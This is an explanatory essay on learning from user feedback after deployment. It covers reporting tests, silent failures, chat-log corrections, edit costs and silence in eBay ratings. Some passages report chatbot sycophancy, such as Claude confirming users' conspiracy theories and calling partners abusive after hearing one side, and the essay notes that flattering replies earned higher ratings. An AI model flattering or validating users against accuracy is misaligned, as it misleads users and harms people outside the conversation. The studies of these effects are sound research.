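Anthropic could confirm its users' complaints by finding faulty code, but someone who suspects that a lender's algorithm discriminated against them can't inspect its code and sees only their own result. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many such experiences can be understood only when combined with others, and that many reporting systems don't combine them.

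*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the people who could have been harmed. The group could be women over 65, or sessions that had been idle for an hour. The developer has to define the groups in advance and know how large each one is.

The developer also chooses a factor, β, for how over-represented a group must be in the reports to raise an alarm. If a group makes up 10% of users and β is 1.5, the developer tests whether the group supplies more than 15% of reports. The test is sequential, so the developer can check the result after every new report. Repeating an ordinary significance test that often would greatly increase the risk of a false alarm.

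One version of the test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that more than 15% of reports will come from the group. In a simple version with a fixed stake, the calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the gambler's money by 1.85 after a report from the group, and by 0.85 after a report from anyone else. If exactly 15% of reports come from the group, the bet is fair, because 0.15 × 1.85 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.
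2. Set the alarm at a sum that the gambler is unlikely to reach by luck. In a fair or losing game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $100 is at most 1%. To test 29 groups with at most a 10% chance of any false alarm, set it at 29/0.1, or $290.
3. Flag the group if the money reaches that sum. If 40% of reports come from the group, this takes about 38 reports on average growth.

Dai and colleagues adjust the stake as reports arrive, so that the gambler bets more when the evidence is strong.

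An alarm shows that the group is over-represented among the reports. To conclude that the group suffers more harm, the developer needs an assumption about reporting rates. Suppose the group plausibly files at most b times as many reports per harmful event as the whole population does. Then if the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, its risk of harm is at least β/b times the average.

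For example, a group that makes up 10% of users but files 17.5% of reports has a β of 1.75. If its members report at most 25% more readily than average, their risk is at least 1.4 times the average (1.75/1.25). If they might report twice as readily, the lower bound falls to 0.875, and the reports no longer show that the group faces a higher risk than average. Reporting rates in New York differed between areas by up to a factor of three, so a developer would need evidence before assuming a limit of 25%.

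Accounting for false reports requires another assumption. Dai and colleagues compare the reporting rates of harmed and unharmed group members with the average rate for everyone. If harmed members report at t times the average and unharmed members at f times, with t greater than f, at least (β − f)/(t − f) of the group has suffered harm. With β at 1.5, t at 2 and f at 1, that is at least half the group. If f is 1.5 instead, the bound is zero, because false reports could account for the whole excess. People could deliberately create such an excess by coordinating fake complaints.

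The researchers tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, submitted to a US government database after COVID-19 vaccination. With β at 2, the betting test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men faced the greatest risk. However, the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, while someone monitoring reports at the time would have had to choose it from many possibilities.

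They also used US mortgage data from 2019 to simulate complaints from rejected applicants. They treated the rejection of applicants with healthy finances as the harm to detect. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed an average of 403 to 638 reports, depending on who complained, and the first group it flagged had 1.65 to 1.7 times the average risk. With β at 1.8, it needed between 4,629 and 16,425 reports.

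The results were less reliable when applicants in worse financial health complained more often. In that case, a faster but less rigorous version of the test, with β set to 1.6, flagged groups whose risk averaged only 1.05 times that of the whole population. Those groups really were over-represented among the complaints, but they had suffered almost no extra harm.

Because the test compares groups, it also can't detect a fault that affects everyone equally. It might have helped with Claude Code's memory bug if Anthropic had thought to compare sessions that had been idle for an hour with other sessions.

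### Failures that users don't see or don't mention

Some users don't complain about a failure because they don't know about it, and others know but are too polite to say so. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, used only simulated users to study what happens when a model learns from both kinds.

The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Each model attempted 30 tasks a day. At night, a judge decided which attempts had gone well, and the model trained on those. Kongsilp calls each complete run a "life" and ran 127 of them, most of which lasted between two weeks and a year.

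Most lives took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smaller model first scored about 13 out of 100 on tasks reserved for testing. When the judge knew the true outcome of each attempt, the score rose to 62 within a week and stayed close to that. When the model judged its own work, it averaged 55 after one week but only 27 after two. Five models that judged themselves while seeing the user's comments ran for a year, and three of them finished with a score of zero.

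Kongsilp then gave the job to a separate model that read the user's request and reaction but not the result. The first version read blunt reactions from simulated shoppers, and the models learning from it averaged 40 after two weeks. For the second version, Kongsilp made the shoppers more lifelike, so they might complain, reply vaguely or give up politely.

One shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The judge gave this reaction the highest score, with 92% confidence, so the model trained on the failed attempt. In three of the five runs with this judge, the model trained on one to three attempts that ended with the shopper politely giving up on the first night. Scores in those runs fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. The models had mostly stopped buying anything, so nearly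 all their later training examples were failures too.

The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if they hadn't. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. After two weeks, four of the five lives scored between 53 and 60, close to the score of 63 reached with the true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up.

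Clear approval was rare, so caution left the four surviving models with only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for models trained on true outcomes. By day 60, the surviving models' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp could not establish why. In an earlier experiment, models had kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer lessons.

Across the three versions, seven of 20 lives included a failed attempt in the first night's training, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Early mistakes did so much damage because one failure could make up much of the first night's training, which had at most six lessons.

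Kongsilp also tested the third version on τ²-bench, a customer-service simulation in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The customer sees the conversation but not the database. One customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to complete the task, but the customer said everything was perfect. Of the conversations that the judge accepted as lessons, 80% were failures in which the customer had thanked the agent.

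The judge correctly classified these customers as satisfied, because they did not know about the failures. Their conversations count towards the true satisfaction rate as defined here, so a survey of every customer would have missed the same failures.

After 30 days of these lessons, the larger model's success rate across all test tasks had fallen from 23% to 4%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%. With only three lives in each condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the models that learned from customers ended at 2% and those that learned from true outcomes ended at 35%.

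Kongsilp designed the shoppers' behaviour, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash model played the customers, so these figures don't show how often real people thank an assistant that has failed them, or how badly a larger model would be affected. But the problem with the airline customer doesn't depend on the simulation, because a person's reaction can't reveal an error that the person doesn't know about.

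### Failures that users like

Some users read what a chatbot has written and approve of it, even though it may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead the user to believe something false, make value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their own values.

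A language model rated the conversations, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, including some in which Claude confirmed users' theories that relatives or government agencies were conspiring against them. About one in 2,100 had severe potential for distorted value judgments, and about one in 6,000 for distorted actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Users often asked for this kind of help, for example by repeatedly asking Claude to write messages to a romantic partner.

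In the sample of thumbs ratings, 79.8% were positive. The share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion. These conversations were therefore less common among the thumbs-down ratings, where a developer might look for harm.

The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't theirs. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and later told Claude they regretted it. The researchers often used such regret to identify these cases, so the lower ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. They had less reason to complain because they didn't realize the beliefs were false.

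Many users will notice harm too late to report it. Someone may regret a message a week after sending it and never go back to the conversation. The researchers therefore consider their count of actual harm a likely minimum.

Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but this doesn't show that it became more common in Claude's conversations generally. As models improve, users have fewer basic failures to report, which increases the share of everything else. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 500 are about basic failures. If the failures fall to 200 and nothing else changes, the potentially disempowering share rises from 1% to 1.4%. The researchers also suggest that users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or that different people may have started giving feedback.

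The ratings also can't show how the same person would have rated a less flattering answer. People who ask a chatbot about their relationships may be more generous raters than people who ask about code, although the same pattern held within different topics.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticized what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't.

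Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the real-conflict experiment, they were also 13% more willing to return to the chatbot with similar questions. But the sycophantic replies made people more certain they were right and less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The drop in willingness ranged from 10% for real conflicts to 28% in one of the imagined ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received supportive ones.

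Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as objective or fair. They apparently didn't recognize the flattery, which helps explain why they didn't penalize it. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so the difference in ratings may partly reflect dislike of criticism. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, no outsider had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. But in the imagined disputes, where outsiders had judged the participant to be in the wrong, people still preferred the approving reply. Using such ratings as a reward signal in training can make a model more sycophantic.

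### Harm to people who are not users

Bad advice about a conflict can also hurt the other person in it, who never sees the conversation and can't rate it. Sycophantic replies in the experiments were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view. In *Who's in Charge?*, potentially false beliefs were most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Claude called some users' partners narcissistic or abusive after hearing only one side, and some users appeared to end relationships based on its judgments.

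The true satisfaction rate leaves these people out because it measures only what users think. A developer who got an honest survey answer from every user would still learn nothing about the partners.

Reporting systems can include people other than users. In the mortgage example, the lender uses the algorithm, but rejected applicants submit the reports. They know the lender turned them down, even if they can't tell whether it treated others differently. Comparing their reports can help answer that question. But someone whose partner consulted a chatbot and then left may not know there is anything to report.

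## What corrections add to complaints

A developer who receives a complaint still has to work out what the system should have done. Suppose a user with an American cake recipe asks a chatbot what 350°F is in Celsius, and the chatbot answers 220°C. The right figure is 177°C, which recipes usually round to 180°C. If the plausible answers are the eleven multiples of ten from 150 to 250, the reply "that's wrong" leaves ten of them, and "that's too hot" leaves seven. The correction "it should be 180" leaves only one, if the user is right.

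### What the extra detail is worth

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the difference using the planted errors mentioned earlier. Two models tried to repair each faulty answer, either with no feedback or with one of three levels of feedback. The table gives the share of faults each model repaired.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | Qwen3-8B (smaller) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
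| The answer has this problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| The answer needs this fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The smaller model repaired 21 percentage points more of the faults when given the fix than when given only a complaint. The larger model gained only 6 points, because it could find most of the faults by itself.

The model that inserted each error also wrote the feedback, so the feedback was more reliable than a real user's would be. In real conversations, feedback raised the repair rate from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. Those figures are less certain because they come from an automatic judge that agreed only weakly with a human checker (kappa of 0.24, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

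A complaint can be enough if the model can correct the error once the user points it out. In one experiment, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a maths solution but didn't correct it. Training on solutions rewritten in response to this feedback raised a model's average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

Knowing where the fault lies also helps in training. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked the phrases they liked and disliked and explained why. A model then rewrote the disliked phrases one at a time. Training on these small steps worked better than training on comparisons of two whole answers. If two versions of the cake answer differ only in "220" and "180", the model can't learn from a difference that had nothing to do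 with people's preference.

### Finding corrections in chat logs

Chatbot users mostly make corrections in ordinary messages, so a developer has to find them in the logs. The usual method has four steps:

1. Take each message that a user sent after receiving an answer. Conversations with only one request drop out.
2. Have a language model decide whether the message contains feedback, and of what type.
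3. Discard unusable labels, such as those where the model quotes words that the user never wrote.
4. Turn the rest into training data. An answer that drew praise becomes an example to imitate, and one that drew a bare complaint becomes an example to avoid. For a correction, a model writes a new answer that follows it, and the two answers form a preference pair, with the new one marked as better.

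Some corrections are lost because users don't state them in a new message. In a survey reported in *Mutable Transcripts* (2026), 94.1% of participants said they corrected chatbots by sending a follow-up message, but 35.3% also edited earlier messages and 23.5% started again. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 17 people. A user who edits the original request and resends it may leave no message that looks like feedback.

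Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, did the second step by hand for the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats with 25 models. After they removed offensive and non-English conversations, 223 remained, and 77 of those contained feedback. The table shows how often each type appeared, with examples from the cake conversation.

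| Type of feedback | What the cake user might write | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I meant, what do I set a Celsius oven to?" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Is that for a fan oven?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with the fix | "No, it should be 180" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without the fix | "That's wrong" | 13 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | 9 |

Corrections slightly outnumbered bare complaints here, although they take more effort. Someone who is already typing can add the fix in a few more words, whereas a thumbs-down button doesn't let users include one.

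Automatic labelling was much less reliable. The researchers gave the five definitions to a language model, Mixtral, which marked 134 passages as feedback. Only 58 matched the human labels, so more than half of its labels were wrong, and it missed over 40% of the real feedback. When they left out the definitions and just asked for signs of satisfaction, the model marked 693 passages, none of which matched the human labels.

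Many of the errors were debatable. For example, "Is that for a fan oven?" could mean that the answer left something out, or it could be a new question. Researchers classify such questions differently. The labelling instructions in *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users of coding agents, count a question as a correction if it expresses doubt about a choice the agent made.

*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 checked 148,715 multi-turn conversations for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, and found at least one sign in about 12.8% of them. It agreed with human experts more on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) than on dissatisfaction (0.50), the signal that leads to corrected answers. GPT-4 then summarized what each user wanted, and a model wrote a new answer with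 that summary as an instruction. This produced 20,281 preference pairs.

Other studies found far more feedback in WildChat. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* classified 26.5% of all user messages as further attempts with feedback, and Liu, Zhang and Choi found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages they labelled by hand. Because definitions differ this much, a developer can compare the rate of corrections in two products only if both were measured the same way.

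### Where training on corrections helps

Early results overstated the benefit of training on answers that users had praised. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend trained a model on about 8,400 such answers, and GPT-4 preferred the trained version to the original 78% of the time. But the original had not been trained to chat, and a version trained on the same number of random chats beat it 75% of the time. Choosing praised answers therefore added about three percentage points.

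*WildFeedback* includes a similar comparison for corrections. Training on its pairs raised the Phi 3 model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, from 24.3% to 34.9%. Training on pairs that GPT-4 had chosen without any user feedback raised it to 32.5%, so most of the gain didn't depend on users. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly lower when trained on GPT-4-written answers based on user feedback than on those written without it (39.4% against 40.6%).

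Liu, Zhang and Choi tested directly whether the content of negative feedback helps. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to requests where the user had been dissatisfied. For one it saw only the original request, and for the other it also saw the first answer and the user's feedback. The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new answers to the original requests. They tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex ones. These are the results for the WildChat logs:

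| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Written without the feedback | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Written with the feedback | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The feedback improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the complex ones. With the LMSYS logs, it again lowered both WildBench scores, and the gains on MT-Bench almost disappeared.

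One likely reason is that users often add information that the original request didn't contain. Suppose the cake user replies, "My oven has a fan, so it should be 160." That is right for this user, but a model trained to answer 160 to the original question will give the wrong temperature to people without a fan. In the later study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, a model classified only 47.9% of real feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unspoken wishes may also make a model worse at following clear instructions, which make up most of WildBench.

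Don-Yehiya and colleagues also argue that automatic judges undervalue corrections. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. Answers made without feedback tended to have more changes of style, which the judge seemed to favor.

This is a good objection to one of Liu and colleagues' tests, in which a reward model was given only the original request and scored the answer written with feedback higher 19% of the time. A judge who doesn't know about the fan has no reason to prefer 160. The objection is weaker against the training results, because GPT-4 judged both benchmarks and the feedback helped on one of them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also didn't train any models on the corrected answers.

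The results in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* fit the idea that many corrections are specific to the user who makes them. On a test built from real users' conversations, a model trained on rewrites that used their feedback beat the original ChatGPT answers 52.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% for a model trained on rewrites made without it. On AlpacaEval 2, which has no user history, the two models differed by only half a point.

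These gains depended on heavy filtering with reward models, which removed poor requests and rewrites that scored below the original answer. Without this filter, the improvement on the user test fell from 23.4 points to 2.5. But if automatic judges often miss real corrections, such a filter probably discards some of them too.

### Learning directly from the next message

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both the labelling and the rewriting. Their method uses the fact that a model can often improve its answer after reading the user's reply:

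1. Record how probable the model considers each token of the answer, given the conversation so far.
2. Add the user's next message to the prompt and calculate the probabilities again for the same answer.
3. Take the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first. Training makes tokens with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose the model gave "220" a probability of 60% before reading "it should be 180" and 3% afterwards. The result is log(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training strongly lowers the probability of "220". If the probability of "Celsius" stays at 95%, the result is zero and training doesn't change that word. Most of the answer is also left unchanged if the user moves on to another topic, so the method doesn't need a separate step to decide which messages are feedback.

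The researchers trained several models on about 50,000 follow-up messages from the *WildFeedback* conversations. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on difficult maths and coding questions rose from 14.0% to 15.5%. Training on the same number of messages from unfiltered conversations raised its AlpacaEval 2 score to only 50.7% and lowered its maths and coding score to 13.4%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 1.2 on the maths and coding questions.

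### Measuring errors by the cost of an edit

A user who gets a draft email or a piece of code can correct it without writing to the assistant. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework called PRELUDE that treats the amount of editing as a measure of the assistant's errors. This amount is the smallest number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the final version. The assistant's goal is to minimize the total amount of editing over many drafts.

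The number of tokens a user changes measures their effort better than it measures the seriousness of the error. Correcting a recipe's oven temperature from 220 to 180 changes about one token and keeps the cake from burning. Turning the same recipe into bullet points could change a hundred tokens, even if nothing in it was wrong.

The researchers' algorithm, CIPHER, learns without retraining the model. When the user edits a draft substantially, a language model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edits, such as "bullet points, brief". For each new document, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier documents and adds the preferences recorded for them to the prompt.

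Gao and colleagues tested this on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 playing a user who wanted a different style for each type of document. CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A version that learned one preference from early edits and applied it to every summary increased the amount of editing by 35%, because a style that suited one type of document made the others worse.

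If the user changes nothing, CIPHER records the preference it used as correct. That is reasonable in the simulation, where GPT-4 checks every draft before deciding whether to edit it. A real user may leave a draft alone because it is good, because they have abandoned it, or because they haven't noticed the error. For example, someone who copies the recipe with 220 in it may not notice the mistake until the cake burns.

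Even careful readers sometimes edit drafts that follow their instructions. The researchers gave three people a stated preference and asked them to edit drafts that didn't meet it. They left 60% of CIPHER's drafts unchanged, and this rose only to 77% when a model had the exact preference in its prompt. These people had agreed to check each draft, so when they left one unedited, it was stronger evidence that the draft was acceptable than if a busy user had done the same.

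A developer can also check whether the AI's output is kept. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 6,000 coding sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final saved versions. Code that remains is better evidence of approval than an unedited draft, though programmers also delete good code when their plans change.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares using the cost with two other ways to learn from the same edit, which are training a model to imitate the edited text and training it to prefer that text to the draft. The methods differ when the user fixes only part of a draft. Suppose the user changes 220 to 180 in a recipe but overlooks a line that calls for two tablespoons of salt. A model that imitates the edited recipe also learns to call for too much salt, whereas a preference pair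 shows only that the edited recipe is better than the first one. In simulations, a combination of methods did better than any one alone.

### When the user is wrong

Suppose the chatbot correctly answers 180°C and the user replies, "No, it's 200." The extraction model labels the reply as a correction, another model changes the answer to 200°C, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give everyone the wrong temperature.

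Mistaken corrections make up a larger share of all corrections as a system improves. Suppose, as an invented example, that users correct 20% of wrong answers and mistakenly "correct" 1% of right ones. If a chatbot gets 95% of 10,000 answers right, it receives 100 valid corrections and 95 mistaken ones. If it gets 99% right, it receives 20 valid corrections and 99 mistaken ones, so a developer who trains on all of them mostly teaches errors. The share of mistaken corrections rises with accuracy whenever both rates stay constant.

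Misra and colleagues expect edits to be of reasonable quality because users need the result for themselves. That gives users a reason to be careful, but they may still lack the knowledge to correct an answer. The theory also assumes that users change a worse answer into a better one more often than the reverse. It defines the better answer as the one that needs less editing, so if most users wrongly change 180 to 200, 200 counts as better.

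Where possible, a developer should check a correction with an objective test. A program can convert 350°F to Celsius or run the corrected code, but it can't determine whether a summary is fair. A developer can also wait until several users independently make the same correction. This filters out individual users' slips but not common misconceptions, and many real errors will never get a second correction.

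Asking a language model to check whether the user is right is easier, but it works worst on errors the model can't fix by itself, which is where corrections are most valuable. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of answers in which only one had fixed a planted error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error by itself, but 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback to fix it.

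Learning from the next message has the same weakness. If the model still favors 180 after reading "no, it's 200", its probabilities hardly change and it learns little. If it accepts a wrong correction, training reinforces the mistake. When Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user whose style preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model quickly reversed as well. Such quick adaptation is useful for style but risky for facts, and the researchers acknowledge that the method can't by itself tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback.

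A chatbot can dispute a user's correction during the conversation, which gives the user a chance to withdraw it. But *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that, across five languages, when models push back on false statements they tend to do so indirectly and mix in agreement. A study with 300 people suggested that such replies may fail to correct the user's belief. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends letting people revise their own corrections, since they sometimes make a mistake without realizing it, but this helps only if they notice the mistake later.

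Some users also knowingly ask for things they shouldn't get. Liu and colleagues found users praising models for answering requests the models should have refused. Shi and colleagues added the instruction "The response should be safe" when generating preferred answers, but say this is not foolproof.

### Who takes the trouble to correct

People correct a system when they know enough to see the error and expect that correcting it will get them a better result. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend found about 15 times as much negative feedback as positive in the LMSYS logs, which fits the earlier point that users gain nothing from giving praise. The design standards recommend showing the corrected result immediately and saving the change so that people don't have to repeat it.

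Programmers meet both conditions, since they can often judge the code and have to work with it afterwards. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted coding sessions by how the user behaved, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who has a steady goal and corrects the agent's work in detail. This type was the most common even in "vibe coding" sessions, where users leave the coding to the agent, accounting for 36.7% of them. The agents generally did what users asked in 87.5% of all sessions, so frequent corrections don't necessarily mean a session failed.

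People who ask a question because they don't know the answer are less able to correct a wrong one. Someone who knew that 350°F was about 180°C wouldn't have needed to ask. A user who corrects the chatbot has probably half-remembered the figure or looked it up elsewhere, and most people who get the same wrong answer can do neither before they start baking. Developers should therefore expect few corrections on the subjects where users rely on the system most, such as an unfamiliar illness or a foreign legal system.

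Users are a better authority on their own words and wishes. Someone who corrects a wrongly transcribed name may mistype it, but they know what they said. In *The Gift of Feedback*, Zhou, Prabhavalkar and colleagues (2023) trained Google's speech recognition models on corrections that people made on their own devices. The models got better at recognizing new terms without getting worse at ordinary speech.

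## How to interpret silence

Most users neither complain nor correct anything, so a developer has to interpret their silence. In the 10,000-conversation example, 99.5% of satisfied users and 95% of dissatisfied users say nothing, so silence raises the chance that a user was satisfied only from 90% to 90.4%.

The calculation is simplest with odds, meaning the number of satisfied users for each dissatisfied one:

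odds of satisfaction after silence = odds before × (1 − r+) / (1 − r−)

In the example, the odds that a user is satisfied start at 9 to 1, and silence multiplies them by 0.995/0.95, or about 1.05. With other response rates, silence can be strong evidence of either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. The rows below all start from 90% satisfaction.

| r+ | r− | Chance that a silent user was satisfied |
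|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 90.4% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 94.7% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 80% | 5% | 65.5% |

Silence is strong evidence of satisfaction only if most dissatisfied users would have spoken. If satisfied users are more likely to speak than dissatisfied ones, as in the last row, silence suggests dissatisfaction.

Repeated silence from the same person is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who never rates anything would stay silent however good or bad the answers were. If 20 silent conversations were independent evidence, they would multiply the odds in the original example by about 2.5, but 20 from the same person should change the odds by less.

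### Silent buyers on eBay

Fear of retaliation gave unhappy eBay buyers a reason to stay silent. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) estimated how many did, using 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers rated 68% of these sales and sellers rated 77%. About 99% of the buyers' ratings were positive.

A developer with only thumbs ratings has two counts and three unknowns. Ratings from both sides of a sale provide the missing information, on two assumptions: people either report their true opinion or say nothing, and a buyer's decision to report depends only on how the buyer feels. Here is an invented example with 2,000 sales:

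| Seller's rating | Sales | Buyer positive | Buyer negative | Buyer silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,000 | 720 | 20 | 260 |
| Negative | 1,000 | 320 | 120 | 560 |

The response rates follow in four steps:

1. Let each positive rating stand for x satisfied buyers, counting the silent ones, and each negative rating for y dissatisfied buyers.
2. In the first row, 720x + 20y = 1,000. Many pairs fit, including x = 1 with y = 14, and x = 1.25 with y = 5.
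3. In the second row, 320x + 120y = 1,000. Only x = 1.25 with y = 5 fits both rows.
4. Satisfied buyers therefore respond 80% of the time (1/1.25) and dissatisfied buyers 20% of the time (1/5). The 1,040 positive ratings represent 1,300 satisfied buyers, so true satisfaction is 65%, although 88% of the ratings are positive.

The seller's rating helps because it sorts the sales into two groups with different shares of satisfied buyers. If buyers' satisfaction were unrelated to sellers', the two shares would be the same and the second equation would add no information to the first.

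Dellarocas and Wood used three levels of satisfaction to match eBay's positive, neutral and negative ratings. If silence counts as a fourth response, each sale has 16 possible combinations of buyer and seller responses, which give 15 independent equations for 14 unknowns. The model has to assume that ratings are honest. They proved that if satisfied people may leave bad ratings and dissatisfied people good ones, the model is not identifiable, however many rating options the site offers.

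The other assumption was false on eBay, where each side could see the other's rating before responding. The researchers therefore also recorded who rated first. When both sides rate, their ratings can form nine combinations, each in two orders, which makes 18 patterns. In six more patterns only one side rates, and in one neither does, for a total of 25. But letting the first rating influence the second raises the number of unknowns to 33, too many to estimate from 25 patterns.

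To solve this, they used the date of every rating. Satisfied traders tend to rate sooner, because a bad sale often involves delays and arguments before anyone gives up on it. The full model assumes that the waiting times follow a standard curve, the lognormal distribution, and estimates how much a rating from one side speeds up or slows down the other. It gave these results for buyers:

| Buyer's experience | Share of sales | Chance of rating if the seller hasn't yet |
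|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 78.6% |

After a positive rating from the seller, satisfied buyers left positive ratings at 3.3 times their previous rate, while mildly dissatisfied buyers left neutral ratings at about a third of their previous rate. Very dissatisfied buyers became 2.5 times as quick to leave a negative rating, probably because the seller had already rated them and could no longer retaliate. The 2006 paper calls this rigorous evidence that traders return favours and injuries. In the journal version, Dellarocas and Wood (2008) say more cautiously that the results are "consistent with" this behaviour.

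The simpler model, which ignores the order of ratings, estimates that 81.5% of buyers were satisfied and that 82% of satisfied buyers left a rating, compared with under 2% of mildly dissatisfied ones. Out of 100 buyers, about 32 would then be silent, and 14 of those would be satisfied. Learning that a buyer left no rating therefore lowers the estimated chance that they were satisfied from 81.5% to about 45%.

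These estimates are far more believable than 99%, but they depend on very little direct evidence of mild dissatisfaction. Buyers left only 163 neutral ratings, which in the full model represent about 10,400 mildly dissatisfied buyers, or 64 each. The researchers defended the assumption of honesty by arguing that traders who will never meet again gain nothing by lying. But Bolton and colleagues later found that some dissatisfied eBay buyers left positive public ratings.

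Dellarocas and Wood recommended that eBay publish the number of silent transactions for each trader. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) counted silent transactions against sellers. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales and receive one negative rating, but one gets 79 positive ratings and the other 49. Nearly all the ratings are positive for both, but dividing positive ratings by total sales gives scores of 79% and 49%.

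That score equals q·r+, so it ranks sellers correctly if satisfied buyers are equally willing to rate all of them. But in the coin auctions, buyers were less likely to rate sellers who already had high feedback scores, whether the sale went well or badly. Counting silence against sellers would therefore make established sellers look worse than they were.

### Searches that end without a click

Search engines rarely ask for ratings, so their developers rely on clicks. They generally treated an abandoned search, in which the user neither clicks on a result nor tries another query, as a failure. *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) pointed out that the user may have found the answer on the results page. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate and leave.

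The three Google researchers sampled 3,600 searches from one week in 2008 that users had not followed with a click or another query within 24 hours. They first judged from the wording of each query alone whether an ideal results page could have met the user's need. The table shows how often they answered yes or maybe.

| Country | Mobile | PC |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
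| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

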